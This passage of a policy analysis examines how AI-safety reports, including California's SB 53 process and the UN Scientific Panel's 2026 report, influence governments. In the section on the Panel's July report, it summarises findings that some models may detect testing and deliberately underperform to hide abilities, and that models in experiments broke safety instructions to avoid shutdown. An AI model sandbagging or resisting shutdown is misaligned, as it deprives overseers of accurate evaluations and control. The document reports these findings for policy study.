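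Databases also leave out documents that governments keep private, such as ministerial briefings and early drafts, which are the most likely to contain conclusive evidence of influence. Freedom of information requests can recover a few of them, usually late.

Finding no citation of a report in a law or official document is weak evidence that the report did not influence it. If, for illustration, officials cited a report in 15 per cent of the texts it influenced and 3 per cent of the texts it did not, finding no citation in a text would lower the probability of influence only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

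### Which research AI policy documents cite

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study AI policy. They found many more AI policy documents from 2018 onwards, with the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations in the lead. The research cited in these documents came mostly from prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. This may mean that officials trust established journals. It may also be partly because matching software identifies articles in such journals most easily and has more difficulty with works such as expert reports issued by ministries.

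In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links to research articles to separate direct from indirect influence. Influence is indirect when, for example, a ministry cites an intergovernmental report that cites a scientific paper. They found that indirect routes were important and that intergovernmental organisations were the main intermediaries. A national strategy that never mentions the International AI Safety Report could therefore still draw on it through another body's publication.

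Each extra link adds doubt, however. Love's study of US federal rules found a one-in-three rate of textual change. If two links each had that rate, independently of one another, only about one chain in nine would carry a change through both. Indirect routes show where to look for influence but are weak evidence of how much there was.

Overlapping authorship also makes citations harder to interpret. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations between 2015 and 2023 to their authors. A small group of scientists, closely connected by co-authorship across countries, dominated. When two official documents cite different papers for the same idea, those papers may therefore come from one circle of colleagues. AI consensus statements raise the same difficulty because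 their authors overlap.

Studies of "AI policy" documents may count academic papers rather than official ones. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) tracked how often "AI policy" publications cite preprints. They sampled academic works that matched the words "AI" and "policy" in a scholarly database, so their results describe what academics cite when they write about policy. The sample included 6,252 works from the United States, 6,165 from Europe and 1,045 from South Korea. Tran and colleagues cite a related study as showing that preprints rose from 5 per cent of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. If that study sampled academic works in the same way, its figures do not describe what officials cite.

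### Evidence on its way to US regulators

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and must consider written comments, which anyone may submit. Scientists, companies and campaigners use these comments to bring research to officials' attention. In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined what evidence commenters supply on AI.

The researchers searched the US government's official journal for AI-related terms, got 208 results and kept 40 dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40, from ten agencies, were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped those under two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations. Tested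 against passages that people had marked by hand, the model had an F1 score between 0.81 and 0.86. F1 combines the share of citations found with the share of extracted citations that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

Businesses cited less than every other type of commenter except individuals. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

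Of 779 commenters, 55.8 per cent cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them produced more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 included companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups, so self-citation depended more on the organisation than on its sector. Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of the research articles cited, and 43.5 per cent of the distinct preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Businesses cited their own research less often than universities did, but when they did, 64.1 per cent of it was in preprint form.

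Tran and colleagues argue that these patterns challenge the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. That seems right for public comments, but they note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, which the study did not measure. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the options open to officials, because those groups cite many kinds of source. This inference is weaker, because the data do not record which options a comment favoured, and varied sources can all support the same option.

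The study shows only a plausible route by which consensus statements could influence policy. It sorts citations by type of source, so the International AI Safety Report could count as a research article in one comment and a government resource in another, depending on which copy the commenter linked to. It did not examine the context of each citation. Many of the dockets had not produced a regulation, so in those cases there was no outcome against which to test influence.

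### Four kinds of citation

It is useful to check how officials use each citation. In a passing mention, they only note that a report exists, as when they list recent international initiatives in a strategy. They could delete the mention without changing anything else in the document.

Officials may also cite a report for a fact, such as a finding about what current models can do. The citation shows that someone consulted the report, but the fact may have played no part in the decision, and another source might have supplied it equally well.

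When officials give a particular recommendation as the reason for a particular clause, they go further than citing it. This is usually the closest that public documents come to explaining why a clause was included, although the people who write these explanations have an interest in making the bill look well founded.

Official texts can borrow wording with or without citing its source. The OECD's list includes a text that adopts the organisation's 2024 definition of an AI system as its foundation. Distinctive wording is unlikely to recur by chance, but it can pass through several documents before it reaches a law. It is therefore better evidence of where a phrase originated than of which document the drafters used.

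### The record behind California's SB 53

All four kinds are easier to tell apart in a real bill. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, objecting that its approach was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to Wiener's office, Newsom convened a group of experts that September to supply that analysis, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes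 of SB 1047*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the International AI Safety Report in *SB 53* (2025), its briefing for a hearing on 16 July. The briefing first gives critics' view that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation, then answers with a quotation from the report, which concedes that early action on thin evidence might prove unnecessary but warns that waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The quotation supports legislating in general rather than any particular clause.

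In the same briefing, the committee's analysts described Newsom's veto message as a call to address "the evidence dilemma", the International AI Safety Report's name for the problem of deciding before the evidence is in. Newsom did not use the phrase in the passage they quote, and he vetoed the bill months before the report's first full edition came out in January 2025. The analysts were restating an older argument in the report's vocabulary, which is a small example of conceptual use. They could also have picked up the phrase from commentary on the report.

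| Date (2025) | Document | Report cited | What the citation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Assembly committee analysis | International AI Safety Report | Answers critics who call the evidence too thin |
| 16 July | Assembly committee analysis | Working Group report | Gives the reason for the bill and for specific amendments |
| 11 September | Assembly committee analysis | Working Group report | Gives the reason for the bill |
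| September | Text of SB 53 | Working Group | Names the group in the Legislature's findings |
| 29 September | Governor's announcement | Working Group report | Credits experts whom the Governor had convened |

By September, the opening synopsis no longer included the quotation, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysts based the case on the Working Group alone. The bill's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also mention the Working Group. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that the experts had met "at the request of Governor Newsom".

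These citations show why the cleaning steps matter. A raw count gives the Working Group four documents and the International AI Safety Report one, all concerning a single bill. Newsom convened the Working Group, so his announcement is a self-citation. On a strict view, so is every other document from the state of California, which leaves the group with no independent citations. The international report's one citation still counts because the Assembly had no part in commissioning the report. That citation is more independent evidence, though of a much smaller effect.

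The reasons given for a bill's provisions are worth checking again after the bill changes. In July, the committee proposed amendments that its analysts said drew on further Working Group recommendations. Two months later, several of these amendments remained in the bill in some form.

| Proposed in July | Position in the September analysis |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose the capability levels at which they consider a model dangerous | Kept, as part of each large developer's published framework |
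| Imminent threats reported within 24 hours | Kept |
| Yearly anonymous summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports | Kept, with the incident summaries moved to another agency |
| Disclosure of whether a developer can still shut a model down | Absent from the summary of the bill |
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Removed |

The audits are the most informative case because the July analysts had explicitly tied them to the Working Group's recommendation on third-party assessment. The September text required large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. A researcher who stopped at the July analysis would have credited the Working Group with an audit requirement that never became law. The analysts listed 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower and attributed them to "opposition concerns", so the opponents' influence on the final form of SB 53 is at least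 as well documented as the experts'.

### From the international report to the bill

To show that the International AI Safety Report influenced SB 53 through the Working Group's report, a researcher would have to test separately whether the first report influenced the second and whether the second influenced SB 53.

For the first link, the Working Group's leaders certainly knew of the international report. In July 2025 Li and Cuéllar put their names to a description of it as well placed to bring together evidence for AI governance. They did so after their own report came out, so this only helps the claim pass a hoop test. The committee's July synopsis presents the two reports side by side and does not trace one to the other. The international report also recommends no policies, so the Working Group could have taken findings about risk from it, but not the Working Group's own proposals on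 transparency or audits.

The second link is much stronger. The timing fits, the bill's findings name the group, and both committee analyses describe the bill as an attempt to implement its recommendations. But the Working Group cannot have originated the main ideas, because SB 1047 had already included written safety protocols, risk assessments and third-party audits in 2024. Wiener's office offers another source, describing SB 53 as a way to codify safety practices that California's leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. Wiener already supported guardrails, and he said that the Working Group's report "affirms" the need for them.

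Governor Newsom vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025, after receiving the analysis he had requested from the Working Group. The two bills were very different, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the second a "pared-down successor" to the first. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the plan for a new state agency. Newsom might have signed a bill this mild without any expert report. The Working Group's most likely contribution was to the law's form, with its emphasis on disclosure, and perhaps to its timing, because the group gave a governor who had demanded evidence a reason to sign within a year.

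On the four-step scale, the Working Group's report reaches step 4, with a plausible causal link to the form of the obligation. The International AI Safety Report reaches step 2, as an argument in a committee briefing. An interview with the analysts who chose the quotation, or a dated draft of the Working Group's recommendations, could strengthen or weaken this assessment.

Publication dates alone rule out most open letters as influences on the bill. The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out after the committee had considered the revised text, and the Statement on Superintelligence and Pacing the Frontier both appeared after Newsom had signed the bill. Only the 2023 letters were early enough to have influenced how it was written.

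### Reading the trail in other jurisdictions

One state's documents don't show how often legislation elsewhere cites scientists' statements. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and British government and parliamentary papers each need a separate search that covers drafts and consultation papers as well as final texts. The same citation would also carry different weight in each place.

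A reference to the International AI Safety Report in a British government paper is close to self-citation. A parliamentary committee using the report to criticise ministers would be better evidence of influence. The EU has a representative on the report's advisory panel, so a mention in the EU's Code of Practice is unsurprising. Wording borrowed from the report would be stronger evidence if it appeared in one of the Code's operative commitments and was absent from earlier drafts.

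New York and Illinois had no part in producing the report. Legislators often copy from other states, so a bill written there after SB 53 might reproduce its definitions. That would show the influence of California's law, but to connect the wording with the scientists, an analyst would need a committee memo or sponsor's statement that cites their work directly, or a phrase that appears in the report and not in SB 53.

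## The path from the UN scientific panel to government decisions

UN member governments set up the process for handling the Panel's findings before the Panel had produced any. The Panel's forty experts write an assessment and present it to the Global Dialogue. The two ambassadors who chair the Dialogue then publish a summary of the discussion, and states can take up the same subjects in the General Assembly or at home. A finding can be left out at any of these stages. Most stages produce a dated text, so an analyst can trace one finding, such as the Panel's warning about losing control of AI systems, and see which stages it reached.

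### Consensus in 2025, a vote in 2026

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Consensus means no state asked for a vote, though some may have had reservations. Less than six months later, one of them asked for a vote.

The Assembly gave the Dialogue a modest task. The programme for its closing session, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, describes a platform where governments and others discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), the two bodies seek coordination and consensus on some issues and avoid others, without trying to enforce a universal approach. The two bodies can therefore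 reach step 4 of the scale only if governments take a further decision.

The Panel's mandate is similarly narrow. It writes an annual report on existing research and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It records where scientists agree and disagree, and its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI, so the Panel left out autonomous weapons, which states discuss separately, and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Chatham House saw a difficulty with this limit because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses.

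Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 include two experts from the United States and two from China. The Assembly can normally approve such a list without a vote, but the United States requested one.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the tally and the speeches. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

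The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than on technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom its delegate accused of close links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

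Neither government was disputing the Panel's science, because the Panel had not yet published any. This matters for later evidence. If Washington ignores the Panel's findings, it may be doing so because it rejects the UN's role in AI, whatever it thinks of the evidence. The same United Nations record also shows what other governments wanted from the new body:

| Speaker in February 2026 | Request or hope for the Panel |
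|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Agree how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and publish those rules |
| European Union, with 15 other states | Protect its scientific excellence and independence |
| Group of 77 and China (developing countries) | Part of a wider aim of including developing countries fairly in AI governance |
| China | Treat capacity-building as a "core issue" |
| Iran | Hear the voice of developing countries |

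Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. China asked the Panel to focus on this almost five months before the first report appeared. If the Panel and a government later agree on capacity-building, the government may have influenced the Panel, or both may have started with the same view.

### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The panel describes the report as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

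The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". In the report, the Panel explains why it is hard to check how well safeguards work. Developers design most of the safety tests, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many tests have become so easy that they cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may recognise that they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring badly.

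The Panel also lists possible responses. Researchers can test how a model carries out tasks in a changing environment, but these tests cost more than a quiz. They can study what happens inside the model, but outside researchers often lack the access to do so. They can also monitor a model after release, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way as one that runs on its developer's computers. The Panel concludes that the problem is "serious but not insurmountable".

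On loss of control, the Panel argues that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make existing weaknesses more dangerous. Models in laboratory experiments have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Safety tests may also miss the problem if a model can hide its abilities or intentions. The Panel describes agents as a "step change" for governance because institutions built to oversee models that only produce text are not suited to systems that act in the world.

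The strongest claim associated with the report is that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. It comes from Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, in a United Nations (2026) press release, and is not in the report's findings. The Panel says more cautiously that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An official who quotes Bengio's version has used the report's publicity and may not have read the report.

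The evidence dilemma, which California's committee analysts had already borrowed from the International AI Safety Report, also appears in the Panel's report. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report as its source, which is close to self-citation because Bengio leads both bodies. The overlap also makes later influence harder to trace, because a minister who mentions the evidence dilemma in 2027 could have found it in either report. Governments that had no part in the safety report may have learned of the idea from the Panel's.

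The Panel is equally explicit about what it does not know. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but scientists poorly understand the extent of the risk or the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. They also cannot say whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up across an economy. The most serious gap for policymakers concerns governance instruments. The Panel counted more than 40 types, from legislation to company codes, and found little evidence of how well they work. Governments therefore cannot learn from the report which law to pass, which makes instrumental use difficult, at least until the Panel publishes its planned brief on the instruments' effectiveness.

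The ban on policy advice leaves some room for interpretation. On chatbots and children, the Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These sentences come close to recommendations, and an analyst can check whether governments act on them. The Panel does not ask for a treaty, a pause or a list of prohibitions.

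Governments did not all have the same access to these details, because the Panel's web page offered the executive summary in the UN's six official languages but the full report only in English and French. The summary includes the warnings about deception and loss of control, so the language gap cannot explain why a government overlooked them. But when an official who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish repeats the Panel's words, the summary is the more likely source.

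### What attendance in Geneva measured

The Panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, five days after publishing it. Delegations from 163 countries, about 84 per cent of the UN's members, took part in the two-day Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

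These figures differ by more than a thousand people, which may reflect different ways of counting, such as registrations instead of arrivals. Even an exact count would measure only visibility, not how many delegates had read the report or changed their views. Some ministers might also have travelled to Geneva anyway, because the AI for Good Global Summit and a forum on the information society took place there in the same week.

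Attendance does show that more countries are taking part in international discussions on governing AI. The Panel cites an estimate from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in the main discussions. If both counts refer to the UN's 193 members, only 75 countries were already involved, so at least 88 of the 163 delegations in Geneva came from countries that had been left out. Many states were eager to "finally have a say", as El Salvador's co-chair put it in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

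The UN process gave those 88 or more governments a seat in the talks, which other forums had not done. This is a modest case of leverage by the process, but it is not evidence of scientific influence, because the Assembly had opened the Dialogue to every member state before the Panel had any members. The delegations would probably have come even if the Panel had missed its deadline.

### Which governments used the report

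The transcripts are a closer test of influence than attendance because they show who used the Panel's work and for what. The UN makes them with speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. They contain garbled names and abbreviations, and a search for "panel" also returns mentions of panel discussions. An analyst therefore has to read the speeches and compare the facts in them with the Panel's report.

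The warning about loss of control would most likely appear in the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, opened with facts that also appear in the Panel's report. American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. She cited the preliminary assessment for the figure of 118 countries outside the main talks.

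The many matching facts make it very likely that she or her staff used the report to argue about fairness. She warned that the countries with the most computing power also decide which risks get measured and which languages get tested. She then proposed making national rules minimally compatible before the 2027 Dialogue, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. She also wanted people to be able to revoke an AI agent's permissions, which was the closest she came to the Panel's concern about control.

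Two facts make this example weaker evidence of the Panel's influence. Costa Rica and Spain had steered resolution 79/325 through the Assembly, so their governments were already committed to the Panel's success. A citation from Costa Rica therefore shows less than one from an uninvolved government would. The figure of 118 countries also came from UNCTAD's 2025 report, which was available before the Panel existed, so she could have made the same argument without the Panel. The Panel gave her a convenient collection of facts and the authority of an independent body, which is a smaller contribution than the argument itself.

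Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited the Panel's presentation as evidence of a shift from overseeing fixed models to governing systems whose behaviour changes. He then added that a UN laboratory in Valencia had found evidence of the same shift. Gill speaks for the organisation that set up the Panel, so his citation is not evidence that the Panel influenced governments.

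Japan is a more useful case. A moderator asked which existing instruments could form a common foundation, and an adviser to the Japanese government named the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. He said Japan had based its national guidelines and its AI law on the OECD principles. He did not mention the Panel, but the question was about legal and policy instruments, not scientific assessments. His reply shows that Japan had a source of common rules that predates the UN's and had already influenced a law.

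Rebecca Finlay, the other co-chair, heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and does not represent a government. She asked states to invest in the Panel and link it with other assessments, including the Singapore Consensus. None of these four speakers repeated the warning about loss of control, although their session was about safety. Diplomats may have written their speeches before 1 July, so the omission is only weak evidence that they had rejected or missed the finding.

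The Geneva speeches are therefore firm evidence of step 1 of the scale. A government representative noticed the report and used facts from it in public, but nothing in the record of the speeches suggests that those facts had changed her government's position.

### What survived in the co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. States did not negotiate it, so it records the co-chairs' judgement about where governments and other participants agreed. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), reproduces the summary's four "areas of emerging convergence", which can be compared with the Panel's report and the documents that came before it.

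| Area in the summary | Related passage by the Panel | Earlier source of the theme |
|---|---|---|
| AI has promise for development but also risks, and countries need capacity as well as access | Access to AI does not give a country the capacity to influence its development | Resolution 79/325, on AI's social, economic and other implications |
| Divides in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits | A few firms and countries control the main inputs | Resolution 79/325, on capacity gaps |
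| Human rights and the protection of children must be considered throughout AI's life cycle | AI-generated abuse images, harmful chatbots and privacy | Resolution 79/325, on human rights |
| No government can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a platform | A UN platform is a promising option | The Global Digital Compact, in which states promised the Dialogue |
| No equivalent | Deception, tests that models recognise, loss of control | None among the four themes |

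As in Befani's example, the broad agreement in the first four rows is weak evidence of influence, and exact wording is more informative. The co-chairs refer to AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The United Nations page on the Dialogue's themes quotes the same six adjectives, in the same order, from the 2025 resolution. The clearest borrowing in the four areas is therefore from a text that governments agreed before the Panel existed.

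One phrase in the co-chairs' summary may come from the Panel. The co-chairs say that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", and the Panel had written that AI capacity "is not about access alone". The co-chairs had the report and heard the Panel present it, so the claim passes a hoop test. But the idea is common in development policy, and CADE reports that participants had called for a move beyond access. For illustration, if an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that the phrase came from the Panel, and thinks the match is four times as likely if it did than if it did not, the probability rises to 50 per cent. An early draft of the summary, or an interview with its writers, could settle this.

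If the phrase came from the Panel, the report would reach step 2 through conceptual use, but the phrase would not commit any government to paying for the capacity.

The warning about loss of control does not appear in any of the four areas. Neither do the words "safe" and "safety", although one of the Dialogue's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The only part of that theme that remains is interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules should work together. The co-chairs ask governments to weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, but they do not name a risk that only the most capable systems would pose. A mention of catastrophic risk elsewhere in the 18 pages would show that a participant had raised it, but not that the co-chairs saw governments converging on it.

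Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, had called on the co-chairs on 3 July to put red lines in the Dialogue's official outcomes. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a more detailed request, which civil society coalitions made in their own account of the Dialogue, for prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and systems that add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas cover human rights and harm to children but prohibit nothing. A ban on lethal uses by armed forces would have gone beyond the Dialogue's mandate.

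This was a setback for the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, who were seeking an agreement through the Dialogue's outcome document and a brief from the Panel. The Panel's planned briefs cover the environment, child safety, governance instruments and several industries, among other topics, but not red lines, though the list leaves room for more.

The simplest explanation for what the co-chairs kept is that they reflected governments' priorities. In the consultation before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity appears in two of the four areas. The summary's emphasis would be expected from an intergovernmental meeting even without a scientific report.

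The ranking also suggests why delegations took up some parts of the report more than others. The Panel's facts about computing power and languages helped many delegations argue for something they already wanted. Its warning about loss of control offered most of them no obvious benefit, because they have no frontier laboratories to regulate. This fits Weiss's point about research and its partisans, since a large bloc of states promoted the inequality findings, while mostly scientists and campaigners promoted the findings on loss of control.

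The Panel devoted substantial passages to protecting children. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on child safety among advanced economies at another summit that summer. The agreement the co-chairs found on children therefore has several possible causes, including that governments were already reaching it elsewhere.

### September and November in New York

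The summary appeared about two weeks before High-Level Week, when heads of state and government gather for the General Assembly. On 30 September, Joris de Mooij wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the AI debate had intensified sharply in the preceding weeks as leading researchers and technology executives warned about increasingly capable systems. Two of those executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported.

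The briefing shows how hard it is to credit later decisions to the Panel. Council members had received its report in July, but the two executives run companies that hold the test results the Panel says governments rarely see. They could draw on knowledge the Panel lacked, and they also had commercial interests in what governments decided. A government that became more worried about AI after 23 September could have been responding to the executives, to that summer's incidents and model releases, or to the scientists.

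The Panel also cannot report on some of the questions that matter most to the Council, which deals with peace and security, because the Assembly has barred the Panel from assessing military AI. An invitation to brief the Council counts only as visibility, but a Council resolution that repeated one of the Panel's findings would be stronger evidence of influence.

In November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, on a draft resolution on AI. The United States and the EU were among those that objected. Together, the votes show that support for the UN's work on AI became more contested as states moved from procedural to substantive questions.

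| Date | Decision | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Create the Panel and the Dialogue | Consensus, no vote | | |
| 12 February 2026 | Appoint the Panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Second Committee draft | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Opposition rose from 2 votes to 57, and 183 states took part in November, up from 121 in February. The two questions differed, however, so the drop in support does not show that governments had lost confidence in the Panel. The best evidence of this is the EU, which welcomed the Panel in February and asked the Panel's members to protect their independence. Its objection in November may have had nothing to do with the science. The United States' objection in November was predictable because it had rejected the whole process in February, before the Panel had reported anything.

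A vote tally cannot show whether the Panel's findings influenced the Committee's decision. Evidence of influence would be in the drafts and in delegates' speeches explaining their votes. A line in the preamble welcoming the Panel's report would be step 2, but it would be weak evidence because UN drafters routinely list earlier UN documents. A clause on testing or oversight that entered the draft after July, in words close to the Panel's, would be stronger evidence. The strongest would be a delegation that changed its vote and gave a finding as the reason. Without evidence of this kind, the vote cannot be credited to the Panel at any step.

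Even then, the result would not be an enforceable obligation, because the Second Committee's drafts go to the full Assembly, whose resolutions do not generally bind member states. The Assembly can create UN bodies and approve UN spending, as it did when it set up the Panel, but it cannot make a government pass a law on AI.

### Early foundations or the lowest common denominator

Defenders of the process can reply that all this happened within fifteen months of the founding resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the case for the UN is that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value its legitimacy, because no other platform lets every country take part. Turning that legitimacy into rules takes time. Procedures had to be invented for the first meeting, and the Panel had less than five months to write its report. De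 Mooij sees the first cycle as having put a universal process in place and found broad areas of agreement. He expects the second to work towards common understandings on particular priorities.

The case against rests on the same universality. De Mooij himself says that the inclusiveness that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder, and that states struggle to get past the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence fit this description, since few governments would oppose protecting children or cooperating more, and none has to change a law because of the four areas. Shared words can also conceal different duties. In the same Geneva session, a speaker from Infosys, an IT company, explained that in one international standard "transparency" means that people can explain the model, while under EU law it means adequate evidence and system logs.

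The two accounts agree about 2026 but disagree about what should come next. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and in October the President of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair it. If the process is building common ground, its next summary should be more specific than the last, with an agreed set of risk categories, for example. Costa Rica's list of shared terms and common incident reporting is useful because anyone can check it. If the 2027 chairs publish the same four areas again with nothing more specific, the case for the slow view will weaken, though one more year is a short period in diplomacy.

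Any progress on that list would need its own test of what caused it. Japan's adviser told the Geneva session that his government was already comparing its framework for advanced AI with that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and had found far more similarities than differences. If the 2027 Dialogue adopts comparable risk categories, those categories might come from that comparison or from the OECD. The UN might contribute by extending them to countries that had no part in either.

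The next report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will be harder to use as evidence of scientists' influence on governments than the first. The Panel has said that it will take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. This may make its work more useful to governments, but it also lets governments influence the Panel. If the 2027 report gives more space to capacity-building and governments then quote it on that subject, they may be repeating their own priorities. Findings that governments did not ask for, such as those on loss of control, will then be the better test of whether the scientists are changing what governments do.

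## Changes in government positions

Step 3 of the scale is a change in a government's position, which is easy to confuse with a change in tone. Officials in several capitals changed their tone on AI safety during 2025 and 2026, sometimes more than once.

### How to code a position

Researchers reduce that risk by coding government positions. They write a scale and choose the dates on which they will apply it, then use public documents to score each government on each date. They have to fix the dates in advance because politicians can contradict themselves within days. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that after the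 summit he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". An analyst free to pick the date could code him as either opposing regulation or accepting moderate rules.

The scale below separates international cooperation from rules at home, because a government can move on one and stand still on the other.

| Level | International cooperation on AI safety | Rules at home for advanced AI |
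|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects it | Opposes new rules |
| 1 | Joins voluntary texts or talks | Relies on voluntary measures |
| 2 | Accepts a standing role for the UN | Has promised or proposed binding rules |
| 3 | Supports binding international limits | Defends binding rules it has adopted |

Coders also need a rule for conflicting evidence. A sensible rule gives the most weight to laws, executive orders and agency mandates, then to signatures and votes, then to prepared speeches. Remarks to reporters count only when there is no stronger evidence. A government that joins a UN consensus gets level 2 for international cooperation, unless its officials later speak against the UN's role.

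Two people should code the positions separately. Five governments at four dates on two questions make 40 codes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the coders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 36 codes (0.90) and would have agreed on 0.40 by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.83. The four disagreements are more worth examining than the score, because they usually occur where a government has been ambiguous.

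Counting mentions of AI is a poor way to measure changes in government positions. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. AI became much more visible in the debate, but a speech praising AI and one calling for a ban add equally to the count.

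Keyword searches of American documents are even more misleading. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). His reason, given in his speech to the UN a week earlier, was that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. His officials now write "super intelligence", or SI, for the whole technology. A search of federal documents for the vocabulary of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would therefore find a sudden surge unrelated to the Statement.

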